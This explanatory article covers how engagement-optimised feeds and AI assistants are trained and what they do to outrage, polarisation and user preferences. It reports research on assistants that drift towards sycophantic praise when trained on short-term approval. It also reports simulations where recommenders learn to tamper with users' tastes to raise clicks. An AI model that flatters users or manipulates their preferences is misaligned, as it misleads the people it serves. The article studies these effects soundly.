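# Effects of engagement-optimised feeds and AI assistants on outrage, polarisation, dependence and skill

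## How feeds and chatbots are optimised for engagement

A social media feed is the list of posts a person sees when they open a service such as X, TikTok or Facebook. The simplest kind, the reverse-chronological feed, shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Most large services now instead use a ranking algorithm, a program that scores posts to determine which ones a user sees and in what order. The makers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude also adjust them based on how people react to them. Some of these reactions are engagement, which means measurable use of a service, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares, viewing time, messages sent and return visits. Engagement optimisation means choosing what a feed shows or how an assistant responds in order to increase predicted or measured engagement.

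Companies have a commercial reason to optimise feeds and chatbots for engagement, since more use tends to bring in more advertising or subscription money. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes engagement as the main target of most recommender systems, the programs that pick items for users out of a large stock. Critics worry that optimising for the reactions that are easiest to record also rewards anger, flattery and dependence.

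### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network to have published parts of its ranking code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The researchers in that article were critical of the January 2026 release. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) reported that the working weights, which matter most here, came out on 13 August 2026.

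When a user opens X's "For You" feed, the system first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. The notes to X's May release (X, 2026) describe two main sources. The first is recent posts from accounts the user follows. The second is a search of everyone else's posts using two neural networks, one that turns the user's history into a list of numbers and one that does the same for each post. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and keeps the posts with the highest totals. For example, if the entries stood for sport and politics, a user at (0.9, 0.1) would score 0.9 with a post purely about sport (1, 0) and 0.1 with one purely about politics (0, 1). In practice, the entries are learned in training and nobody labels them. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.

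A larger model then takes the user's record of likes, replies and shares and estimates the chance that they will like each remaining post, reply to it, repost it, click on it, mute its author, report it and so on. X's May notes list fifteen such actions, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, counts about sixty. The model evaluates each post separately, so its predictions for one post don't depend on the other posts in the batch.

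The next step turns the predictions into one number. Each action has a weight, and the system multiplies and adds:

Score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Suppose a feed ranks two posts using only likes and replies. Post A is a friend's news, with a 0.20 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply. Post B is an insult, with a 0.05 chance of a like and a 0.06 chance of a reply. If both actions weigh 1, A scores 0.21 and B scores 0.11, so A ranks first. If a reply weighs 10 and a like still weighs 1, A scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 and B scores 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65, so B ranks first. With the same predictions, B ranks first whenever a reply weighs more than three times as much as a like, even though the formula has no term for insults.

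X's real weights are well past that point. According to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, the 2023 code gave a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, a ratio of 27. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found weights of 0.5 and 5 in the August 2026 code, the same tenfold ratio as in the example. But the August code raises the reply weight to 20 for an original post from a mutual (someone the user follows and who follows back), and it multiplies the whole score of a stranger's post by 0.75.

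| Weights | Post A | Post B | On top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like 1, reply 1 | 0.210 | 0.110 | A |
| Like 1, reply 10 | 0.300 | 0.650 | B |
| Twitter 2023: like 0.5, reply 13.5 | 0.235 | 0.835 | B |
| X, August 2026: like 0.5, reply 5 | 0.150 | 0.325 | B |
| X, August 2026, A from a mutual and B from a stranger | 0.300 | 0.244 | A |

X added the rule for mutuals to reduce ragebait. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote on 18 August that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait" and that X had therefore given it a "15x boost" for friends' posts (Engadget, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, 2026). The boost in the published code is smaller, adding 15 to the base weight of 5, which makes the reply weight four times as large. The rule also does not address insults from mutuals.

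Negative predictions matter at least as much. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who goes through each release, puts the August weight of a predicted "not interested" at −43.2. In the fourth row of the table, B leads by 0.175, and it would lose that lead if its chance of drawing a "not interested" were about 0.004, or one in 250, higher than A's. So whether the formula favours insults depends heavily on how often people tell the platform that they don't want to see an insult, which the example left out both for those who would answer it and for those who would only scroll past.

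These weights multiply the predicted chances that one viewer will take each action, not the number of likes or reports a post already has. So although a report had a weight of −234 in August and a like 0.5, one report doesn't cancel 468 likes, as some people claimed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that, according to comments in the code, the weights also make up for how rare an action is, since a tiny probability needs a large multiplier to have a noticeable effect. A tenfold weight on replies therefore doesn't mean that X values a reply ten times as much.

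After adding up each post's score, the system makes some corrections. For instance, a second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score and a third 43.75%, so that one busy account can't fill the screen. The system then sorts the remaining posts, takes the top 50, does a final check for things like spam and gore, and shows about 35.

The most recent release, from after 24 November 2026, keeps this structure but changes the weights. Mick reports that a like now weighs 0.708 and a "not interested" −55.72. X has also begun to label posts that fish for replies. The sum for a labelled post is supposed to leave out its predicted replies, which would remove nearly all of post B's score. The public code is missing one switch for this, which Mick guesses is on. Because of changes like these, any account of "the algorithm" goes out of date quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's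 *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* made the same point about the 2023 weights, which had already changed once by the time of writing.

The platform logs how users respond to the posts it shows them and trains the next version of the model on those logs. De Pasquale and colleagues list several distortions that this produces. Users can only react to what they see, so a missing like may mean that they weren't interested or just that they never saw the post. Posts near the top get attention because of their position. People who make content also shift towards whatever formats got a reaction last time. If the platform shows post B first, it gets replies that post A had no chance to get, and the next model is trained on more examples of insults that people answered.

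A comment in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) concludes that X's algorithm can favour anger without anyone at X programming it to, if the model has learned that anger holds attention. This correctly explains how it could happen, but it isn't evidence of how much it does happen, and the weights on "not interested" and "report" work against it.

A slower feedback loop involves the people who choose the weights in the ranking formula. They commonly use A/B tests, in which they give random groups of users different versions of the feed and compare the results. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes platforms as looking for the version that best keeps users coming back. A feed can therefore be optimised for engagement both in what the model predicts and in how the company chooses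 the formula.

### How user reactions enter an assistant

To build an assistant, a designer first trains a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. The designer then draws on user reactions to fine-tune the model, which means training it further towards a narrower target. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes the common method. People judge the model's replies, often by choosing the better of two, and the designer trains a second model, the preference model, to predict those judgements. The preference model can then score any number of new replies without further human input, and fine-tuning pushes the assistant towards replies that score well.

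In the usual mathematical form, the preference model gives every reply a score *r*, and

Chance that people prefer reply 1 to reply 2 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two options with equal scores have an even chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these percentages fit the choices people made.

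Suppose that many users show the assistant a weak business plan. One reply praises the plan, and another points out that the money runs out in the fourth month. If 73 of every 100 raters pick the praise, it scores one point higher, and fine-tuning makes the assistant favour praise even in conversations that nobody rated. Sensible raters can make this choice because they judge the replies on the spot, before the money runs out. Sharma and colleagues note that most preference data records short-term preferences, and that this can encourage sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree or praise beyond what the facts warrant. Designers now also train assistants on synthetic examples generated from written specifications of how the assistant should behave, though human feedback remains central.

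Training a preference model on ratings doesn't involve engagement in the strict sense, because the ratings don't record whether the rater came back. Return visits can influence the assistant later, through product tests. A company can give two versions to two random groups, watch for a few weeks and keep the version that people return to more. Choosing between two finished versions is much less precise than fine-tuning on many thousands of comparisons, but a company that does it at every release is still selecting for return visits.

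Features around the model can also increase engagement without changing the model itself. Memory stores facts from earlier conversations and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Notifications prompt a user to open the app. Memory is harder to classify because it can improve the answers and also make it inconvenient to switch to a rival that lacks those facts. If return visits rise after a company introduces memory, the increase alone doesn't show which effect caused it.

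### Engagement, approval and reliance

Public debate about feeds and chatbots often conflates systems that designers optimise for engagement, systems that they optimise for immediate approval, and systems that people come to depend on although nobody intended it. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to send an angry email to a manager. An assistant selected for engagement would score well by prolonging the conversation, perhaps by asking what else the manager has done. An assistant selected for approval would score well by calling the email justified, even if the user then gave a thumbs-up and left. A third assistant, selected for neither, writes a calm, sensible draft that works, and the user then relies on it for every difficult email.

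The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A company can deal with the first assistant by no longer using return visits to measure success. For the second, it would have to change what raters judge or ask them again a month later. Neither change would affect the third, whose fault, if it is one, is being good at what the user asked for. Some reliance is harmless. For example, Sharma and colleagues don't count it as a loss of control over one's life when a person who gets GPS loses the skill of navigating by the stars.

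Real systems combine engagement signals with users' judgements. X's formula mostly uses engagement, but it also includes "not interested", which works more like a rating. The two are harder to separate in assistants. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for signs that an exchange could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more thumbs-up than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this could reflect a weakness in training on short-term approval, or a robust desire among people to defer. Better ratings would help if the first explanation is right, but the reliance would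 probably persist if the second is.

Their data also include users who repeatedly asked for ready-to-send romantic messages, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Measured by message count, this is very high engagement, but it could look the same whether or not the designer had aimed for long conversations.

### Reading the evidence

Heavy use fits all three cases, so counting hours won't distinguish them or show what a system does to people. The best way to measure a system's effects is a randomised experiment. Researchers randomly assign people to, say, a ranked feed or a reverse-chronological one. The groups differ only by chance at the start, so a later difference too big to be chance comes from the feed. Twitter ran such experiments, and Milli and colleagues cite them as showing that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the platform. A weakness of these experiments is that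 they change the feed for only a few people while the rest of the network stays the same. If everybody switched feeds, the people who write the posts would adapt too.

Without random assignment, a study can show a correlation but can't isolate its cause. Milli and colleagues point out that emotional posts may get more engagement because users chose to follow emotional accounts, rather than because ranking algorithms promote them. Similarly, later studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and outside links, after its recommendations had been blamed for drawing people down "rabbit holes".

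Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's ranked timeline in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked timeline and the ten newest from accounts the user followed, then had the user rate them all in random order. Because both sets depend on the same person's choices of whom to follow, those choices can't explain the whole difference between them. But the researchers didn't assign users to one feed or the other, so the audit can't show how months of reading either feed affect a person's politics.

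The audit was also preregistered, meaning the researchers filed their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. They tested 26 outcomes. At the usual threshold, which produces a false positive in about one of every twenty tests where there is no effect, about 1.3 of the 26 would appear significant even if the algorithm did nothing. Researchers who can choose what to report after seeing the results can publish those and omit the rest. Correcting for the number of tests also helps, and the audit's findings held up after such a correction. Preregistration keeps failed predictions visible too. Milli and colleagues had predicted that the ranked timeline would leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, but readers reported more of all four emotions.

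Studies measure outcomes on different scales, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations (SD). One standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average. In the audit, tweets from the ranked timeline were 0.24 SD more partisan than those from the chronological timeline. If partisanship followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be more partisan than about 59% of the chronological ones, where 50% would mean no difference. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but this leaves out the stakes and the number of people involved. An average also doesn't show how an effect is spread. An effect of 0.02 SD on distress could mean that everybody became slightly more distressed, or that one person in fifty got worse by a full standard deviation while the others did not change.

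## Whether engagement shows what people want

Companies that rank feeds for engagement can defend the practice with a short argument:

1. People engage with what they prefer.
2. Ranking does not alter their preferences.
3. So a feed that maximises engagement serves its users.

The first premise treats engagement as a revealed preference, which is what a person's behaviour suggests they want. The rival measure is reflective preference, which is what a person says they want after considering the question. Milli and colleagues note that economists often trust behaviour more, because people's answers may not predict what they do and may reflect what they think the researcher hopes to hear. For example, a woman might tell a survey that she wants more foreign news and then spend the evening watching cooking videos. On this view, the videos are better evidence of what she wants because she gave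 up her time to watch them.

We can judge whether a feed serves a user only against a standard that the feed doesn't change. If the feed first makes her angry about immigration and then shows her posts about immigration, her clicks show that the posts suit the person she has become, but not that the feed did her any good.

Engagement ranking can also be defended on moral grounds. If users' behaviour doesn't decide which post goes at the top, the opinion of a company, a regulator or a researcher will. People unwind with gossip, and some enjoy arguing with strangers. They may call it a waste of time in a survey only because that is the respectable answer. This is a good objection to a company that replaces its users' judgement with its own, but a much weaker one to a company that asks users what they want and gives their answers some weight. The answers and the clicks come from the same people,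 so the remaining disagreement is about which to trust.

### Two selves sharing one feed

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest has nearly emptied the bowl, and the host has to decide whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. The host could refill a bowl of salad without this worry.

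Their model splits each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self reacts only to the post on the screen. If the post appeals to it, the user moves on to the next post without deciding anything. If it doesn't, the reflective self chooses whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing that the impulsive self may keep the user there too long.

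The average post is worth *v* to the user's reflective self, and the user's alternative use of the time is worth *W*. After each post, the reflective self still wants more with probability *q*. A post hooks the impulsive self with probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

A session then has two phases. While the reflective self still wants more, each post brings a net gain of *v* − *W*, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average. After that the user scrolls on only because posts keep hooking the impulsive self. This lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on average, each of which costs *W* and gives the reflective self nothing. Adding the phases together:

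Average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Average benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the benefit would be negative, the user stays away and both figures are zero. Suppose *W* is 1, *v* is 3, *q* is 0.8 and *p* is 0. The user reads five posts, gains 2 from each and leaves with a benefit of 10. The company then tries different content.

| Feed | Posts per session | Benefit to the reflective self |
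|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 10 |
| Posts hold the user's interest for longer (*q* = 8/9) | 9 | 18 |
| Posts are more moreish (*p* = 0.8) | 9 | 6 |
| More posts, each worth less (*q* = 8/9, *v* = 1.5) | 9 | 4.5 |
| Posts are very moreish (*p* = 0.9) | 14 | 1 |
| Posts are slightly more moreish again (*p* = 0.92) | 0 | 0 |

Three of these feeds produce sessions of nine posts, so a company that looks only at session length can't tell them apart, even though one nearly doubles the benefit and another cuts it by more than half. A company that cared only about its users' happiness would have the same problem, so Kleinberg and colleagues think the profit motive doesn't fully explain it.

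The fourth row poses a different problem for the defence, because the impulsive self plays no part in it and the user wants every post. For example, a feed might show a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. Both premises can therefore be true and the conclusion still false, because people can engage only with what they prefer and be worse off with a feed that engages them for longer.

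In the last two rows, engagement rises as the company makes its posts more moreish, then drops to zero when the user quits. With these numbers, engagement peaks at 15 posts per session, where the benefit is zero. Some moreishness can be good for the user if more moreish posts are also somewhat better. If *v* is 3 + *p*, for example, the reflective self does best when *p* is about 0.55, but engagement keeps rising until *p* is about 0.94, where the benefit is zero.

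Kleinberg and colleagues prove in a model that maximising engagement is close to the best a company can do for its users if no post is very moreish (likely to keep people scrolling when they would rather stop) and all posts are worth about the same. A company could check whether its feed meets these conditions by surveying people after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and later falls, the posts are probably valuable but also moreish. The company could also ask how long people had meant to stay, because in the model the unwanted part of a session depends only on how moreish the posts are.

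The model can't refute the first premise by itself, because it assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones, which a defender of engagement would dispute. Someone who thinks that the impulsive self's enjoyment also counts would add it to the benefit, which would make the third row look better. The model also assumes that users correctly foresee how an average visit will go, which favours platforms. Under that assumption, nobody is worse off on average than if they had never opened the app, but real people who keep underestimating how long they will stay could be worse off.

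### What users say about the feed's choices

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment that bears on whether real people resemble the model. It compared recommendations fitted to what people actually wanted with recommendations fitted to what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the "actual" recommendations and enjoyed them more. But they felt that their time was better spent on the "ideal" ones, and they were more willing to pay for the service that made them and more inclined to use it again. The greater enjoyment supports the defender's point that giving in to temptation is worth something. The other results suggest that clicks can favour the "actual" recommender while return visits favour the "ideal" one, though people who are inclined to return may not do so.

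In the Twitter audit described earlier, Milli and colleagues also asked the 806 users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one shown from their own feeds. The biggest difference between the ranked and chronological timelines was in anger. Ranked tweets expressed 0.47 SD more anger and left readers feeling 0.27 SD angrier. For political tweets alone, the differences were 0.75 and 0.37 SD. Ranked tweets also expressed 0.24 SD more hostility towards the other political side and left readers feeling 0.17 SD worse about their own political opponents.

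Users wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 SD, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18 SD. The ranked timeline nevertheless kept people on Twitter for longer, so for politics, what users did differed from what they said they wanted. Both differences in SD are small by the usual rule of thumb. People may also be least willing to admit what they enjoy when it comes to politics, and the audit can't rule that out. Still, the results suggest that engagement is a rough guide to what people want from the feed as a whole, but that for political tweets, the angriest part of the feed, it is a poor guide.

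Milli and colleagues built a feed from people's answers by scoring the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated (1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no") and keeping the top ten. This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other side. Ranking tweets by people's answers may therefore reinforce echo chambers, in which people mostly meet opinions they already hold.

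Reflection thus doesn't always make people's preferences more fair-minded. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with earlier research on Facebook, where ranking by stated preference showed people less from their own racial or religious group than ranking by engagement did. On reflection, people may reject a bias towards their own race but accept one towards their own party. The small pool of tweets also matters. Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of the twenty, so there may have been few polite tweets from the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without the extra exposure to the reader's own side. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also found that feeds ranked by values users choose for themselves differ substantially from engagement-driven ones.

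### Values, replies and X's answer

The broadest test so far compares feeds with people's values instead of their opinions of single posts. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024. Each filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism, and installed a browser extension that collected their "For You" feed and the posts from accounts they followed. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated how much the algorithm amplified posts expressing each value, compared with the other posts from followed accounts.

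Finally, they correlated each person's ranking of the 19 values with the amplification of those values. A correlation of 1 would mean that the algorithm promoted values in the person's own order of importance, and −1 in the reverse order. The average was −0.150, with −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. Yet the accounts that people had chosen to follow matched their values fairly well, with a correlation of 0.302. In a preregistered replication, the correlation for the algorithm was again clearly negative for Democrats, at −0.199, but slightly positive for Republicans, at 0.037. The evidence that X's algorithm promotes content contrary to users' values is therefore much stronger for Democrats than for Republicans.

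These correlations are weak and easy to over-read. The paper seems to compare every user with amplification estimates for the sample as a whole. Those estimates show the algorithm promoting posts about obeying rules, security and tradition, and demoting posts about caring and concern for others. If X did this for everyone, people who rank caring first would get a negative correlation even if the system had learned nothing about them personally. The correlations therefore don't establish the opening claim of 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), that the algorithm learns what readers hate and shows them more of it.

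Epstein and colleagues have a more personal explanation, based on people's replies. They tracked what people did in the 24 hours after the feeds were collected. The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values, with average correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 in both parties. For posts they replied to, the average correlation was only 0.056 for Republicans and −0.070 for Democrats, which means that Democrats tended to reply to posts that went slightly against their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with a post she dislikes could therefore be shown more posts like it.

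The evidence for that loop is thin. The data contain 961 labelled acts of engagement by 149 people, and only about 65 of those acts (6.8%) were replies. Epstein and colleagues say that a larger study still has to test the mechanism causally. More than nine in ten of the recorded acts were likes and reposts, which went mostly to content in line with people's values, so Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* goes beyond the data when it says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. On these figures, the first premise holds for most engagement but fails for some replies. The mistake would then be mainly in giving so much weight to replies, the behaviour that is hardest to interpret, rather than in learning from behaviour at all.

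Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied that this was "no longer true", because the boost for friends' posts, introduced a month earlier, had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The change came almost two years after Epstein and colleagues collected their data, so it doesn't contradict their findings. Bier also supported part of their explanation when he wrote, in the post quoted by 404 Media, that X knew angry replies were causing people to see more of the same. His statement is arguably better evidence for this loop than 65 replies. The evidence for the claimed improvement is weaker. Bier's post gave no data, X made no formal response, and Engadget's reporter saw no such change in their own feed, though that is only one person's impression.

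### How a ranking system could gain by changing its users

The second premise is hard to believe if taken literally, because almost anything people read can change what they want. The more serious worry is that a system might change people because doing so makes them engage more. Whether this happens depends on how far into the future engagement counts towards the system's reward.

Suppose a recommender shows thirty articles to a left-leaning reader who clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. A system rewarded only for the next click shows her left-wing articles every time and gets 12 clicks on average. Now suppose that right-wing articles annoy her and push her further left, so that after ten of them she clicks on 75% of left-wing articles. A system rewarded for clicks across all thirty articles does better by showing her ten right-wing articles first. On average,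 it gets 1 click from those and 15 from the twenty left-wing articles that follow, for a total of 16. Nobody has to program this strategy, because the system can learn it by trying different sequences and measuring how many clicks each one gets.

The click rates come from a simulation in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021), but the figure of ten articles is made up for the example. The recommender was trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error towards the largest total reward over time. It served five types of simulated user, from strong left to strong right. For all but the centrist, it learned to use roughly the first quarter of the sequence to identify the user's side, then to show mostly content from the opposite side, and then to show content from the user's own side to get clicks.

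Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering". Tampering is *learnable* if the system can increase its reward by influencing the user's preferences. A system *exploits* it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations couldn't change preferences. The recommender in their simulation did exploit it, but they had programmed opposing content to polarise the simulated users, and they call their model of polarisation greatly simplified.

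*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that the obvious precaution of rewarding the system only for the next click can fail. A recommender can make its predictions more accurate by getting better at predicting its users or by making them easier to predict. One of the paper's tests reduces the problem to a game in which a program repeatedly chooses between two moves. "Defect" earns half a point more now, and "cooperate" earns a full point more on the next turn. A program that learns only from its present reward should defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

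The researchers then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the programs now learned to cooperate, although the reward for each move still covered only the present. Programs that happened to cooperate had better scores at selection, so they were copied more often. In a toy news recommender, the same selection made predictions more accurate and also made simulated users' interests drift faster and further. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the drift into the simulation, since seeing a topic always increased a user's interest in it. The experiment tested whether selection would lead the recommender to make more use of this effect.

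This is relevant to real feeds because A/B testing is also a form of selection. X's published formula adds up the predicted reactions to a single post and doesn't include later effects. But a company that keeps whichever version brings the most people back is selecting on a longer timescale, whatever formula the feed uses. The comparison is limited because Krueger and colleagues saw more of the effect with large populations and frequent rounds of selection, while a company may be choosing between two versions every few weeks.

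In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used another simulation to estimate how much users could lose. The simulated users drifted towards tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy, and those with certain tastes behaved more predictably and so were easier to serve. The researchers scored users' choices by their tastes at the time, by the tastes they had started with, and by the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

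| Recommender | By tastes at the time (engagement) | By starting tastes | By tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for the present only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Rewarded over time | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Rewarded over time, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system that was rewarded for engagement over time got the most engagement, but its users' choices were worth nothing by the standards they started with. A company that saw only the engagement scores would pick that system. Adding the other two scores to the reward reduced engagement to only slightly below that of the short-sighted system. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which manipulation increases engagement, and they note that not all real settings will be like that.

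A feed can shift people's tastes even if no part of the system is rewarded for shifting them. In a 2026 simulation by De Pasquale and colleagues, each user has an opinion between 0 and 1, and the feed responds only to the user's current opinion, showing content at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. Each item moves the user's opinion a fixed fraction of the way towards the item's position. If the fraction is a tenth, a user who starts at 0.55 reaches 0.98 after thirty items, and one who starts at 0.45 falls to 0.02.

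De Pasquale and colleagues then mixed in random content for 100 simulated users over 30 steps, repeating the simulation 200 times. More random content meant less polarisation and less engagement. It takes a lot of random content to close the gap between the two users in the example, who would still settle at around 0.9 and 0.1 if one item in five were random. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) reaches a related result mathematically. In its model, a recommender that also penalises polarisation can keep opinions stable, but too large a reward for engagement can destabilise them. The influence of content on opinion is an assumption in both papers. De Pasquale and colleagues also assume that people engage only with what they agree with, though they acknowledge that people also engage with things that enrage them.

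### What researchers have observed in deployed systems

All of this evidence on shifting preferences comes from simulated users. It shows that a system rewarded over time can learn to change people's preferences if those preferences change in the way the programmer assumed. It doesn't show that real people's preferences do change that way, or that any company's recommender has learned to exploit this. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured the extent of manipulative influence in practice.

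It isn't even clear how many deployed feeds have the long-horizon rewards that the theory worries about. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote that major platforms such as Facebook had begun to build reinforcement learning into their recommenders, while De Pasquale and colleagues describe it in 2026 as largely experimental and not yet in wide use. Both could be right if companies use it for parts of their systems. (Language models that learn to manipulate from users' feedback are a separate matter, which belongs with flattery in AI assistants.)

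However, there is field evidence that a real ranking can change what people think. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased people's engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), nearly 5,000 people took part, and switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. Whom people follow partly explains this difference (see the section on polarisation).

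Political opinions aren't quite the same as preferences about what to read, but the result is hard to reconcile with the second premise. It doesn't show why the algorithm had this effect. X's ranking may have changed people's opinions merely by showing them different posts, as in the simulation by De Pasquale and colleagues, without having learned that conservative users engage more. This distinction matters little for the defence of engagement, since the premise fails either way, but it matters a great deal for the remedy. Rewarding the algorithm over a shorter period would remove an incentive to manipulate users' preferences, but it wouldn't prevent changes that are only a side effect of the ranking.

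### When people are glad of a taste the feed gave them

Suppose a man with no interest in birds watches a video of a kingfisher to the end, and his feed shows him more like it. A year later he goes birdwatching every weekend and is glad of it. The feed changed his preferences, so the second premise is false for him, but it would be odd to say that the feed had failed him.

Any rule that protects people's existing preferences would wrongly count the birdwatcher's year of bird videos as bad recommendations, because they didn't match his starting tastes. Carroll and colleagues don't want a system to keep people's tastes fixed, which is one reason they also compare users with what they would have become under a random feed. That comparison doesn't solve the birdwatcher's case, because a random feed might never have shown him enough birds to get him interested. They accept that their method will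 sometimes flag harmless changes. Kasirzadeh and Evans give a similar example, in which a user becomes interested in politics unprompted, but a system that relies on an old model of the user's tastes keeps withholding political content.

A user's later approval is not a reliable test either, because the feed has also changed how he judges. Someone whom a feed has made more partisan will often be glad of it and think that he used to be naive. If being glad afterwards were enough to justify the change, the most thorough manipulation would be the easiest to excuse. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the system that scored worst by users' original tastes scored best by the tastes they ended up with.

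Another approach is to ask how the change came about. Krueger and colleagues don't want to prevent people from changing their minds through good arguments or evidence, and they distinguish between removing a system's incentive to change people and giving it an incentive to keep them the same. The test for exploiting user tampering fits well here, which is to ask whether the feed would have shown him the kingfisher even if videos couldn't change anyone. It would have if the reason was that he would probably enjoy it. Showing it because birdwatchers are easy to keep on the app would be tampering, even if things turned out well for him.

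But the test judges what the recommender did, not whether the person is better off. People can regret a taste they acquired without any tampering, or love a hobby they acquired through it. The man's gladness should count for more as evidence that he is better off if it survives his learning how the taste arose, and if he hasn't lost things he cared about before and still cares about, such as sleep or old friends. Birdwatching would probably meet both conditions. The partisan might too, in which case any remaining objection to what the feed did would have to rest on its effects on other people.

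## Moral outrage in ranked feeds

Moral outrage is anger and disgust at a perceived moral violation, usually with a wish to blame or punish someone. People who complain that social media runs on outrage may mean that outrage draws engagement, that ranking algorithms show people more of it, that users then express more of it, or that users come to overestimate how angry other people are. The evidence that outrage draws engagement and that ranking can amplify it is stronger than the evidence that this changes how users behave or what they believe about one another.

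### Anger, rudeness and protest

Researchers often measure toxicity alongside outrage. Google's Perspective API, which many sites use to moderate comments, defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The supplement to *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, by Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), shows how much outrage and toxicity can differ. One of its outraged posts calmly discusses the use of emergency funds to relocate migrants and ends, "Treating human beings like logistical problems is morally disturbing." One of its toxic posts is a delighted message, full of swearing, about somebody fixing the interface of Blender, a graphics program.

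Incivility is broader than toxicity and covers any breach of good manners, such as sarcasm or name-calling, whether or not it drives anyone away. None of these labels shows whether a protest is justified, which depends on whether the wrong took place and whether the response is proportionate. A program that reads only the post can't tell, because true and false accusations can use exactly the same words.

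### Why outrage draws reactions

*Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady et al., 2017) analysed tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional was associated with about 20% more retweets. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady et al., 2021) followed 7,331 Twitter users and found that those who received unusually many likes and retweets for outrage were more likely to express it again later. This could also happen on a chronological feed, because the likes and retweets come from other users.

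In a six-week field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, a browser extension hid toxic posts from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. These users engaged less, and their own posts became less toxic. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) describes this as a possible "multiplier", since users who are shown less toxicity may also post less of it.

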